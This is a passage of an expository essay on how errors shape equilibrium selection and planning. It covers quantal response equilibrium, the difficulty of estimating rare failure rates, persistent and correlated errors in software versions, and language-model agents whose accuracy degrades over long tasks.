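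Suppose each person errs with probability ε. It takes 40 simultaneous mistakes to move the population from everyone playing Risky to everyone playing Safe, but 61 to move it back. The probabilities of these moves are roughly proportional to ε⁴⁰ and ε⁶¹. As ε shrinks, the move back to Risky becomes far rarer than the move to Safe, so the population spends almost all its time with everyone playing Safe, even though everyone would earn more if they all played Risky.

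An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the share of time players spend in it doesn't fall to zero as the error rate does. In two-player games of this kind, with two actions and uniform error rates, the stable equilibrium is the *risk-dominant* one. In a symmetric game, that is the equilibrium whose action earns more on average against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either action. Here Safe earns an average of 5 against such an opponent and Risky earns 4, so the equilibrium where both players choose Safe is risk-dominant.

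The long run can be very long. If each of 100 people errs one time in ten, at least 40 of them err at the same time only about once in 300 trillion periods. *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) cites later work showing that moves between equilibria are typically much faster when people interact only with their neighbours in a network.

### What happens when error rates vary

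Bergin and Lipman questioned the assumption that people deviate equally often in every state. If deviations are experiments, people who already earn 8, the highest payoff in the game, have little reason to try something else. Suppose the error rate is ε near all Safe but only εᵃ near all Risky, for some a above 1. The probability of leaving all Risky is then about ε⁴⁰ᵃ. If a is above 61/40, or about 1.53, leaving all Risky is rarer than leaving all Safe, and the prediction reverses. In very large populations, the threshold for a is 3/2.

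Their much more general theorem applies to any random process with finitely many states in which the next state depends only on the current one. An *invariant distribution* of such a process assigns each state a probability that one more period leaves unchanged. Without mistakes, the example has infinitely many invariant distributions, because any division of probability between all Risky and all Safe is invariant.

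The theorem allows each state i its own error rate εᵢ and makes three assumptions about how errors affect the process:

- The transition probabilities vary continuously with the error rates and equal those of the error-free process when all the rates are zero.
- If every rate is positive, the process can eventually get from any state to any other. It then has exactly one invariant distribution.
- The transition probabilities out of state i depend on εᵢ but not on the other rates.

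Bergin and Lipman prove that letting all the error rates go to zero, in whatever way, can produce in the limit any invariant distribution of the error-free process and no others. In the example, suitable error rates can therefore make the population spend nearly all its time with everyone playing Risky, nearly all its time with everyone playing Safe, or 30% of its time in one of these states and 70% in the other.

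In the simplest case, every ergodic set of the error-free process is a single absorbing state. The proof fixes a small total error rate for these states and divides it among them in different ways. If one of them has an error rate of zero, the population never leaves it after reaching it. A fixed-point argument shows that varying the division produces every possible combination of the shares of time the population spends in each state.

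The theorem relies on error rates that vanish at different speeds. Bergin and Lipman note that if every state's error rate is a fixed multiple of one common ε, the 1993 models still select the same equilibria. But fixed multiples can matter at realistic error rates. Suppose people err 1% of the time near all Risky and 10% of the time near all Safe. The probabilities of leaving all Risky and all Safe are then roughly proportional to 0.01⁴⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁰, and 0.1⁶¹, or 10⁻⁶¹, respectively, so the population spends most of its time at all Risky. If the ratio between the rates stays at ten, the population spends most of its time at all Safe, as the limit predicts, only once the lower rate falls to roughly one in a thousand.

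### Which patterns are plausible?

Bergin and Lipman wanted a theory of why people deviate, to justify restrictions on the mistake rates. They didn't conclude that using mistakes to select equilibria is futile.

Van Damme and Weibull's effort model was meant to provide one. In the example, a mistake lowers a player's payoff by 4 when everyone else plays Risky and by 6 when everyone else plays Safe. Players therefore take more care when everyone plays Safe, which makes a move away from Safe even less likely, so the original prediction stands. The same argument works in every symmetric two-action coordination game, because a mistake always lowers a player's payoff more in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

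Where deviations are less common depends on why players deviate. If they deviate to experiment, there is reason to expect fewer deviations when everyone plays Risky, because people are already doing well. The effort model instead predicts fewer when everyone plays Safe, because a mistake there loses more. Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, argues that van Damme and Weibull's result comes from players' focus on payoff losses, not from the effort of controlling mistakes.

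The effort model's result is also less certain to hold in asymmetric games. Van Damme and Weibull give an example in which two players earn 5 and 1 if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing A is risk-dominant, but player 2 loses only 1 from a mistake there, while every other mistake at an equilibrium loses the player at least 2. If effort costs sometimes make mistakes that lose 1 vastly more common than mistakes that lose 2, player 2's errors can make the risk-dominant equilibrium the easier one to leave. Van Damme and Weibull rule this out with technical conditions that keep all mistake probabilities of the same order of magnitude, and Young's results hold under these conditions.

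Experience may affect error rates too. Bergin and Lipman cite work by Lawrence Blume in which the error rate in a state falls quickly as the population visits it more. Many long-run outcomes are then possible again, because states that the population happens to visit often early on become hard to leave.

### Errors that follow payoffs

In *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, the probability of an error depends on the expected payoffs. Each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of every action and picks the action with the highest total. The errors can represent miscalculations, or influences on the player's payoff that the model leaves out. In equilibrium, the expected payoffs that players use are correct given the resulting choice probabilities.

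Most applications use the *logit* form. If ū_ij(p) is player i's expected payoff from action j when everyone's choice probabilities are p, player i chooses j with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\lambda \bar u_{ij}(p)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda \bar u_{ik}(p)}}.$$

The parameter λ measures how strongly payoffs affect choices. At λ = 0, every action is equally likely. As λ grows, mistakes disappear and the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. Researchers usually estimate a finite λ from data, so these errors, unlike Selten's trembles, stay in the model.

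With λ = 1 in the logit formula, a player in the Risky–Safe game mistakenly chooses Safe about 1.8% of the time when everyone else plays Risky, and Risky about 0.25% of the time when everyone else plays Safe. As λ increases, these probabilities approach zero at different rates. In Myerson's game, Left and Centre give player 2 nearly the same payoff when play is close to (Middle, Centre), so the logit formula makes them about equally likely. The formula therefore rules out that equilibrium, as properness does.

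Quantal response equilibrium often fits data from experiments, including auctions, bargaining and coordination games, much better than Nash equilibrium does. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how much a good fit proves. They show that in any game where finitely many players each choose once from a finite list, any choice probabilities that are all above zero are a quantal response equilibrium for some set of errors averaging zero. This remains true if the errors for different actions must be independent, or if they may be correlated but must all have the same distribution.

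Suppose one of a player's two actions earns 10 less than the other, yet the player chooses it 90% of the time. An error that averages zero can explain this. If the error added to the worse action's payoff is +11 with probability 0.9 and −99 with probability 0.1, and the other action's payoff has no error, the worse action looks better 90% of the time.

The theorem doesn't apply to the logit form, whose errors are independent and identically distributed. That form can fail to fit the data, although in some games it excludes very little. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded to an earlier version of the criticism by restricting the choice probabilities directly. Two of their conditions are that better actions are more likely than worse ones, and that an action becomes more likely if its expected payoff rises while the other actions' payoffs stay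 the same.

Researchers can also hold the error distribution fixed and test whether it predicts behaviour in several games. Haile and colleagues report that most studies instead estimate a new λ for each version of a game. One formal test rejected a fixed distribution, and another study found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across games.

### How people err in experiments

*An Experimental Study of Costly Coordination* tests whether the size of the loss from an error affects behaviour when it doesn't change the Nash equilibria. Players choose how much effort to make, and each receives the lowest effort in the group minus a cost for their own effort. As long as a unit of effort costs less than 1, the best reply is to match the lowest effort of the others, so any common effort level is an equilibrium. If a unit costs 0.75, a player loses 0.75 by putting in one unit too many but only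 0.25 by putting in one too few. Raising the cost reduced effort, and a model with a single noise parameter matched average behaviour in the final periods.

Lim and Neary tested error patterns more directly. They recruited 240 students in Hong Kong for 12 sessions, each with 20 people playing 200 rounds. Everyone chose one of two actions and earned more when more people chose the same one, but one group preferred everyone to choose *a* and the other preferred *b*. In one version, 15 people preferred *a* and the other five had a stronger preference for *b*. The model with uniform errors predicts that this population will spend most of its time at *a* in the long run, while the model with logit errors predicts *b*.

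People chose the best reply to the previous round more than 92% of the time. The remaining 7.6% of choices were enough to move the population from one equilibrium's basin of attraction to another's between 5 and 27 times per session. These deviations didn't look like a constant tremble:

| | Range across the three versions |
|---|---|
| **Deviations when *a* was the best reply** | |
| People who preferred *a* | 1.4–6.5% |
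| People who preferred *b* | 18–35% |
| **Deviations by the same person in the next round** | |
| After a deviation | 46–56% |
| After a best reply | 3–4% |

The deviations didn't fit the logit formula either. Under that formula, their frequency should depend on the difference between the payoffs from the best reply and from the deviation. It depended on the first payoff but not the second. Deviations also became less common over the 200 rounds. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated on purpose to show they were unhappy with the current outcome. Deliberate protests would help explain why deviations came in runs, although a few people who deviated often could produce a similar pattern.

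*A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (2015) reports different results from an experiment on networks. In that experiment, 96% of choices were best replies to the previous round, and people deviated less often when doing so would reduce their payoff more, as payoff-based models predict. Some people deviated more than others, but there was little evidence that deviations clustered in time. Lim and Neary point out that half of the treatments in the network experiment had only six payoff levels, compared with 80 in their own, which made the effect of payoffs harder to measure. The participants also didn't know the network's structure or one another's payoffs, so they may have had less reason to deviate as a signal.

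Both experiments count any departure from the best reply to the previous round as a deviation, whether the person slipped, miscalculated or was looking further ahead. Miscalculations aren't execution errors, even if they look like them in the data. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* tries to separate them out and estimates that small errors in working out what the options are worth account for roughly half of the noise in people's strategic behaviour.

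## Why error probabilities are hard to estimate

Lim and Neary's students made 48,000 choices, of which about 3,600 were deviations. That is enough to compare patterns of errors. But if a robot errs once in a million moves, an engineer who watches 48,000 moves will probably see no errors.

Rare errors are the basis of a common argument against planning with trembles. It has three premises:

- The best strategy depends on the error distribution.
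- Nobody can estimate that distribution accurately enough.
- Acting on a wrong estimate is costly.

Each of the three premises is true of only some problems. Where all three are true, a planner should use a method that needs no error probabilities, such as counting the disturbances a strategy can withstand.

### What the strategy-synthesis papers show

Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017) discuss this difficulty in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, a paper on *strategy synthesis*, in which a program builds a strategy from a description of the game and the goal. They point out that an adversary who controlled the disturbances could cause them at will and make the player fail, and that avoiding this requires a realistic model of the disturbances. They call building such a model "a highly complex task" because disturbances are rare, and add that including it makes the game much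 larger, perhaps too large to solve.

Neider, Totzke and Zimmermann write in *Optimally Resilient Strategies in Pushdown Safety Games* (2019) that finding an appropriate random model of errors is "typically hard". Parts of the environment may be unknown or take a lot of resources to simulate. Grover and colleagues make the same point in one sentence, citing Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann.

All three papers assert that error probabilities are hard to estimate, but don't demonstrate it. None tries to estimate an error distribution or measures the effect of a bad estimate. Grover and colleagues also assume that the planner knows the probabilities of ordinary noise or can learn them from data. If an engineer can learn how often a robot skids, it isn't obvious why they can't also learn how often its controller slips. The slips would have to be much rarer than the skids or harder to observe, which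 depends on the robot.

Modeling simple errors probably doesn't make the game larger. The MDP that Yu and colleagues build for a trembling robot has the same states as the problem without trembles, and only the transition probabilities change. The game grows if error rates depend on something the states don't already record. For example, tracking ten levels of wheel wear would turn 1,000 states into 10,000.

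The 2019 paper also reports a proven obstacle to computation, rather than estimation. A *pushdown* game has a memory that can grow without limit, like the record a computer keeps of procedures that call other procedures. When such a game involves chance, no algorithm can always determine whether a player can reach a goal with probability 1, even if there is only one player and every error probability is known exactly. Finite games like the warehouse don't have this problem.

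### When the best strategy depends on the probabilities

If errors are independent, the long warehouse route is better unless ε is above about 0.28, and a short test can rule out an ε that high. Suppose the robot makes ten moves at exposed steps without an error. A robot with an error rate above 0.26 would do this less than 5% of the time, so the owner can be 95% confident that the long route is better.

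If the long route lowers the value of a delivery by half a percent, the short route is better when ε is below about 0.005. The owner then needs about 600 moves without an error to be equally confident in the short route. Even if the robot's true error rate is one in a thousand moves, it has just a 55% chance of making 600 moves without an error.

In Myerson's three-by-three game, the best choice depends on whether one mistake is more than twice as likely as another. A test without errors puts an upper limit on both probabilities but doesn't limit their ratio, so the tester has to observe mistakes to estimate it.

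For a robot already inside the winning region of an endless patrol, the probabilities don't matter at all.

### How many trials an estimate takes

Suppose each decision goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n decisions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a test, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that would make this result only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

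Showing that the error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. At one move per second, three million moves take 35 days without a break. If the robot makes a single error during that test, the test needs about 4.7 million moves.

To predict losses, an owner needs an estimate of the error rate, not just an upper bound. Estimating a small rate to within 10% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 400 observed errors. A robot that errs once in a thousand moves would take about 400,000 moves to make that many.

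Small differences in the error rate matter more in longer jobs. The table shows a job of 1,000 steps that fails if any step goes wrong.

| Error rate | Chance of completing the job | Chance of exactly one error in a test of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

A robot with the lowest of these three error rates is more than four times as likely to complete the job as one with the highest. But if the owner tests a robot for 1,000 steps and sees one error, all three rates remain plausible.

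A full error distribution contains many probabilities to estimate. A game with 1,000 states and five actions in each has 5,000 combinations of a state and an intended action. Each combination has five probabilities that add up to 1, so four of them are free, which makes 20,000 free probabilities in total. Showing with 95% confidence that one combination's error rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or 15 million for all 5,000 combinations. Making all 5,000 bounds hold together with 95% confidence takes about 58 million.

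A planner may not need all of these numbers. A stationary strategy that doesn't randomise uses only one intended action in each state, so evaluating it takes at most 4,000 probabilities, and fewer if it never reaches some states. Some error rates are also obvious. For example, Yu and colleagues assume that a robot arm never makes an error when it intends to do nothing.

The most important states may be the hardest to observe. On the long route, the robot makes a recovery step only after a slip. If ε is 0.01, that happens about once in 25 trips, so the owner needs about 75,000 trips to see 3,000 recovery steps. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) allows for much rarer transitions. In its proof, the probability of seeing a particular transition during a run can be as low as the smallest transition probability raised to the power of the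 number of states. With ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, that is one in ten billion.

### Testing life-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to software that controls systems such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. If the probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion, a system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours.

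| Copies tested at once | Expected time until the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Observing one failure would still not give a reliable estimate. Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such an expensive system.

Another way to estimate a program's failure rate is to extrapolate from how it improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

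Another approach is to run several versions of a program and multiply their failure probabilities, which is valid only if the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead fail together once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing would probably not include a single joint failure. The calculation for the long warehouse route relies on the same kind of multiplication.

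Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs per second needs 1.1 million years of testing to meet the requirement above. A system that receives one input per day needs 1.3 years, and one that receives one input per month needs 16 days. They doubted that this would help much with real-time systems, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers have to check whether each answer is right.

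Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that engineers can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest safety level, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

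These figures are for failures far rarer than the errors in most planning examples. A robot arm that puts a block in the wrong place one time in ten makes about 100 errors in 1,000 moves, enough to place its error rate between roughly 0.08 and 0.12. The argument that errors are too rare to measure is much more convincing for a robot that almost never errs but causes a disaster when it does.

### Changed conditions and unlisted causes

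An error rate measured before deployment can become out of date as wheels wear down, cleaners polish the floor, and customers order heavier goods. Butler and Finelli assume a constant failure rate, and note that a changing rate would need even more testing because engineers would have to estimate it separately for each point in the mission.

Software's error rate can also change, even though software doesn't wear out. In Butler and Finelli's model, the faults are in the program from the start and particular inputs trigger them. An unchanged robot can therefore have a different error rate in another warehouse, where it receives a different mix of inputs.

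Monitoring can detect such changes if errors are fairly common. A robot that makes 10,000 moves a day and errs once in a thousand makes about ten errors a day, so its owner will notice within days if the rate doubles. If the robot errs once in a million moves, it makes an error about every 100 days, and a doubling could go unnoticed for a year or more. A fleet of 100 similar robots would provide the same evidence 100 times as fast.

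Engineers may not know every cause of error. If they estimate a robot's error rate by adding up the probabilities of a loose wire, a flat battery and a software bug, they leave out any cause they didn't think of. If they test the whole robot instead, the 3/n bound covers every cause present during the test, known or not. But it can't cover a cause that was absent, such as radio interference from equipment that the warehouse installs a year later.

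### Ways to estimate with less data

An engineer can often estimate the probability of a rare accident from the rates of the more common events that lead to it. One method is *fault injection*, which means causing an error deliberately and observing what follows. On the long route with ε = 0.01, the robot is lost about once in 2,500 trips, so observing 100 losses would take about 250,000 trips and 100 robots. Instead, the owner could observe about 100 slips in 2,500 ordinary trips. The owner could then place the robot on a slope 10,000 times, with a net below, and observe about 100 failed recoveries. Multiplying the slip rate per exposed step by the rate of failed recoveries gives the probability of a loss at one exposed step.

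The second test measures how often the robot fails to recover after an artificial slip. If real slips often come from a jammed wheel, a robot placed on the slope with working wheels will recover more often than one that actually slipped, so the estimated loss will be too low.

*Rare-event simulation* makes errors more common inside a computer model and then corrects for the change. Suppose two errors in a row destroy the robot, and each has a probability of 0.001. Both happen in one run in a million, so seeing 100 losses would take about 100 million ordinary runs. If the engineer raises each error rate to 0.1, about 10,000 runs are enough. Each loss then counts as only

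$$\left(\frac{0.001}{0.1}\right)^2=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

of a loss, which gives the correct average of one in a million. This saves a great deal of computing time, but the correction uses the error rate of 0.001, which the engineer has to know already. If the true rate is 0.002, the answer is four times too low.

*Pooling* combines data from similar states. If each of the five intended actions has the same error distribution in all 1,000 states, pooling reduces the number of free probabilities from 20,000 to 20. Showing that every error rate is below one in a thousand then takes 15,000 error-free trials instead of 15 million.

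Pooling can also hide a high error rate in the one state that matters. Suppose the robot errs once in a thousand moves on each of 999 squares, but once in ten at the edge of the loading bay, where sunlight dazzles its camera. If it visits all the squares equally often, its average error rate is only 0.0011. An owner who relied on this average would expect to lose a robot about once in 900 trips on the short route, but would lose one about once in ten trips.

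Statistical model checking estimates unknown transition probabilities from sample runs and uses them to calculate bounds on the chance of success. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) called the statistics in the leading methods "quite naive". *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identified a more serious problem in six earlier papers, whose methods compute a confidence interval and, if it is too wide, collect more data and compute another. Stopping at the first satisfactory interval is like repeating an experiment until the result looks right, so the stated confidence no longer holds.

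Kueffner and colleagues use *confidence sequences*, whose bounds hold at every stage of sampling at once, so a tester can stop at any time. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best. Showing with 95% confidence that a single unknown error rate is below one in a million still takes three million trials without an error. Better statistics can't reduce that number, because any tighter bound would be wrong more than 5% of the time for some true rates.

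Their method also requires runs that enter unsafe states. The warehouse robot would have to fall into the loading bay, which is acceptable in a simulator but expensive in a warehouse. The user must also know which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for those that are. Kueffner and colleagues explain why with the example of a coin tossed forever. The chance of eventually getting heads is 1 if the coin can land heads and 0 if it can't, and nobody can tell which is true from a finite number of tails.

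### What a wrong estimate costs

When the true error rate is close to the break-even point, the better choice is hard to identify, but the wrong one often loses little. Suppose the long warehouse route again carries its half-percent penalty, and the true error rate is 0.006, just above the break-even point. An owner who underestimates the rate and picks the short route loses on average less than 0.1% of the value of a delivery. If the true rate is 0.05, the same mistake loses about 3.5%, but a short test is enough to detect an error rate this high.

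Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, proves a more general result for turn-based stochastic games. Take a stationary strategy that doesn't randomise and is optimal in the estimated game. It remains nearly optimal in the true game if the same transitions are possible in both and their probabilities are close enough. Let |S| be the number of states and η the smallest positive transition probability in the estimated game. The strategy's chance of success is within δ of the best possible if every estimated probability is accurate to within

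$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left[\left(1+\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^{1/(2|S|)}-1\right].$$

For a game with 1,000 states, η = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the estimates must be accurate to about one part in eight million. A strategy may still do well with much worse estimates, because the formula covers the worst case. But Chatterjee gives an example in which small errors in the probabilities change the chance of success in proportion to the size of the error multiplied by the number of states.

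The guarantee fails if the model omits a possible transition, however improbable. In another of Chatterjee's examples, play either stays in one state forever or has a tiny probability at each step of moving permanently to a second state. If the goal is to reach the second state, the chance of success is 0 without that transition and 1 with it.

Leaving a rare error out of the model matters much less when the game has a time limit. Over 1,000 steps, omitting an error with a probability of one in a million per step changes the chance of success by at most 0.001. Chatterjee argues that engineers usually know which changes are possible and are unsure only of their probabilities. This is plausible for execution errors in the model of Yu and colleagues, where a slip always produces another available action. A cautious modeller can follow Selten and give every available action a positive probability.

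How much a wrong estimate matters also depends on where it is wrong. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) studied an agent that has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid, using a model that predicts the results of its moves. They added errors to important predictions in some models, such as the agent's own position, and mainly to irrelevant details in others, such as the position of a wandering object. With two models whose total prediction errors differed by only about 1%, the agent succeeded in 97% and 37% of attempts.

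Across 55 models, total error correlated only weakly with success (rank correlation −0.25), while error in the relevant variables had a correlation of −0.84. Small errors in position did no harm because the planner rounded each position to the correct square. Which errors mattered also depended on the task. A colour that did not matter in one task showed which of two goals was safe in another.

These were inaccurate predictions in a small artificial world rather than execution errors, but the same reasoning applies to estimating error rates. To compare the warehouse routes, the owner needs accurate rates for only nine steps, the five exposed ones and the four recovery steps. A model learned from ordinary operation may not provide them. Rare events contribute little to a model's average error, and Wang and colleagues found that even when learned models had similar average errors, they were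 systematically wrong about rare events that decided whether the agent succeeded.

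## When one error makes another more likely

The long warehouse route is safer if errors are independent, but a jammed wheel that causes a slip will probably still be jammed during the recovery.

### What independence rules out

Selten's trembles are independent, and so are the errors in most planning models, unless the state records something that links them. Many ordinary faults break this assumption. A stuck motor repeats the same wrong move until someone fixes it. Glare from a window can spoil several decisions in a row, or the decisions of several robots at once. A tired operator makes more mistakes towards the end of a shift. A robot that has misunderstood its task isn't making execution errors, though it may look to an observer as if it keeps making them.

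A modeller who knows the cause can add it to the state, though this makes the game larger. Once the state includes whether the wheel is jammed, the remaining errors may well be independent. But the robot has to detect the jam, or its strategy can't respond to it.

Independence also affects which equilibria survive. Van Damme explains that it lets Selten treat a player's decisions as if separate agents made them. In the earlier game where player 1 chooses Out or In, independent trembles eliminated the equilibrium (Out, Right), because a player who went In by accident would almost certainly choose Up next. Suppose instead that after going In by accident, player 1 errs again with probability ρ and chooses Down. Left still earns player 2 a payoff of 1, while Right now earns 2ρ. If ρ is above 1/2, player 2 should play Right, however rare the first error is, and player 1 should stay Out. Van Damme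 notes that allowing correlated trembles typically eliminates fewer equilibria.

### The two routes with persistent errors

The *persistence* of errors, ρ, is the probability that an error is followed by another at the next decision. On the long route, let ε still be the probability of a slip at each exposed step, and let ρ be the probability that the robot then gets the recovery step wrong. The robot is lost at any one exposed step with probability ερ, so it arrives with probability

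$$(1-\varepsilon\rho)^4 .$$

Independent errors are the special case ρ = ε. The short route has no recovery step, so persistence makes no difference there, and at ε = 0.01 it loses 100 robots in 10,000 trips. The long route does much better or much worse, depending on ρ:

| Persistence (ρ) | Chance of arriving by the long route | Robots lost in 10,000 trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent errors) | 0.9996 | 4 |
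| 0.1 | 0.996 | 40 |
| 0.25 | 0.990 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 199 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 394 |

The two routes are equally safe when

$$\rho=\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^{1/4}}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 0.251 at ε = 0.01 and 0.260 at ε = 0.1. The threshold is close to 1/4 because the long route gives the robot four chances to slip instead of one, so it is safer only if fewer than about a quarter of slips are fatal.

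If ρ stays at 0.5, making the robot more reliable by cutting ε from one in a hundred to one in a million makes losses rare on both routes, but the long route still loses about twice as many robots. So the owner can't choose a route from the rate of first errors alone, even if they know it exactly.

A fairly short test can show that ρ is low. If the robot slips 11 times on the long route and recovers every time, the owner can be 95% confident that ρ is below 0.25. At ε = 0.01, observing 11 slips takes about 275 trips.

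Even ε and ρ together don't fully determine the losses. Suppose the robot starts one trip in 50 with a loose wheel and makes the wrong move half the time on that trip, but never errs on the others. Across all trips, it slips at 1% of the exposed steps it would meet if nothing destroyed it, and it fails half its recoveries. These are the same figures as for ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5. But now the danger is concentrated in a few trips, and the robot arrives with probability

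$$0.98+0.02\,(1-0.25)^4\approx 0.986 .$$

That is 137 losses in 10,000 trips instead of 199. Checking the wheels before departure would prevent all of these losses, but it would do nothing if each slip caused the next error, for example by knocking the camera out of line.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

The best-known test of whether errors are independent concerns software. Engineers sometimes write several versions of a program and use the output that most of them produce, so that two correct versions can override a faulty one.

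For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. They ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, and six never failed. But 1,255 of the inputs made more than one version fail, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently.

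No student's mistake caused another's, so the failures must have had something else in common. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced them to faults in the programs. Some students had made equivalent logical errors in the harder parts of the problem. In other cases, different errors caused failures on the same unusual inputs. A difficult input plays the same role here as a bad trip in the loose wheel example.

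Supporters of voting criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* points out that the experiment tested only one hypothesis, that versions fail independently. Voting can still help when that hypothesis is false. The question has become practical again because, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) observes, language models make extra versions cheap to produce. Versions written by the same model may well share its weaknesses.

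### Language models that see their own mistakes

Knight and Leveson's programs shared a cause of failure, whereas *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which one error made the next more likely. The researchers gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied this plan, so the model only had to carry it out. A wrong sum may be more a miscalculation than a slip of the hand, but it is still a failure to carry out a correct plan.

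Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so one mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as wrong. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would have about an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on.

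The drop in accuracy had two likely causes: the model's input was getting longer, and it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the problem of length but still did worse when their history contained errors.

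This is stronger evidence of persistence than a run of natural mistakes would be. Natural mistakes might cluster because some stretches of the task are hard, whereas here the researchers decided how many mistakes to insert.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that answered directly, but asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. So an engineer can sometimes reduce ρ without making first errors rarer.

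### Evidence for a constant error rate

Other data on AI agents fit a constant error rate. The evaluator METR gives agents tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person needs to complete them. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) shows that success falls with task length roughly as it would if the agent had the same risk of failing in every minute of human working time. On this model, an agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes.

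In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves of success against task length can't establish such a decline. Suppose an agent has a 1% risk of failure per minute on half of all tasks and a 10% risk on the other half. The average risk is 5.5% in the first minute. After 30 minutes, the agent has failed most of the hard tasks, and the average risk in the remaining runs is about 1.5%. The risk seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Zhao shows that a rising risk within each task could produce the same kind of curve.

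Running the same task several times helps to separate these explanations. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60% of the sets. Like the students' programs, the agents tended to fail repeatedly on the same problems.

Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models, comparing their accuracy on the same first steps in a short job and in one twice as long. The models were less accurate on those steps in the longer job every time, and longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the difference. An error rate measured on short jobs may therefore be too low for long ones, even without any persistence.

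METR's success rates don't measure persistence directly, because they show whether a run succeeded but not what happened after the first mistake. Persistence doesn't matter if one mistake ruins the task, as on the short warehouse route. But if the agent can recover, the engineer needs step-by-step records that continue after a mistake, like those of Sinha and colleagues.

### The centipede game

In all these examples, an observer knows what the robot or model is supposed to do, but a run of surprising moves by an opponent may not consist of errors.

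Robert Rosenthal illustrated the problem in 1981 with a game now known as the *centipede game*. Two players take turns, and each can either take, which ends the game, or pass. NYU's *More On Extensive Form Games*, a set of lecture notes, uses these payoffs:

| Who takes, and when | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1, first turn | 2 | 0 |
| Player 2, first turn | 1 | 3 |
| Player 1, second turn | 4 | 2 |
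| Player 2, second turn | 3 | 5 |
| … | … | … |
| Player 1, last turn | 100 | 98 |
| Player 2, last turn | 99 | 101 |
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |

On the last turn, player 2 should take 101 instead of passing for 100. Player 1 should foresee this and take 100 one move earlier instead of ending up with 99. Repeating this argument back to the start implies that player 1 should take at once. Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. The players then get 2 and 0, when they could have had about 100 each.

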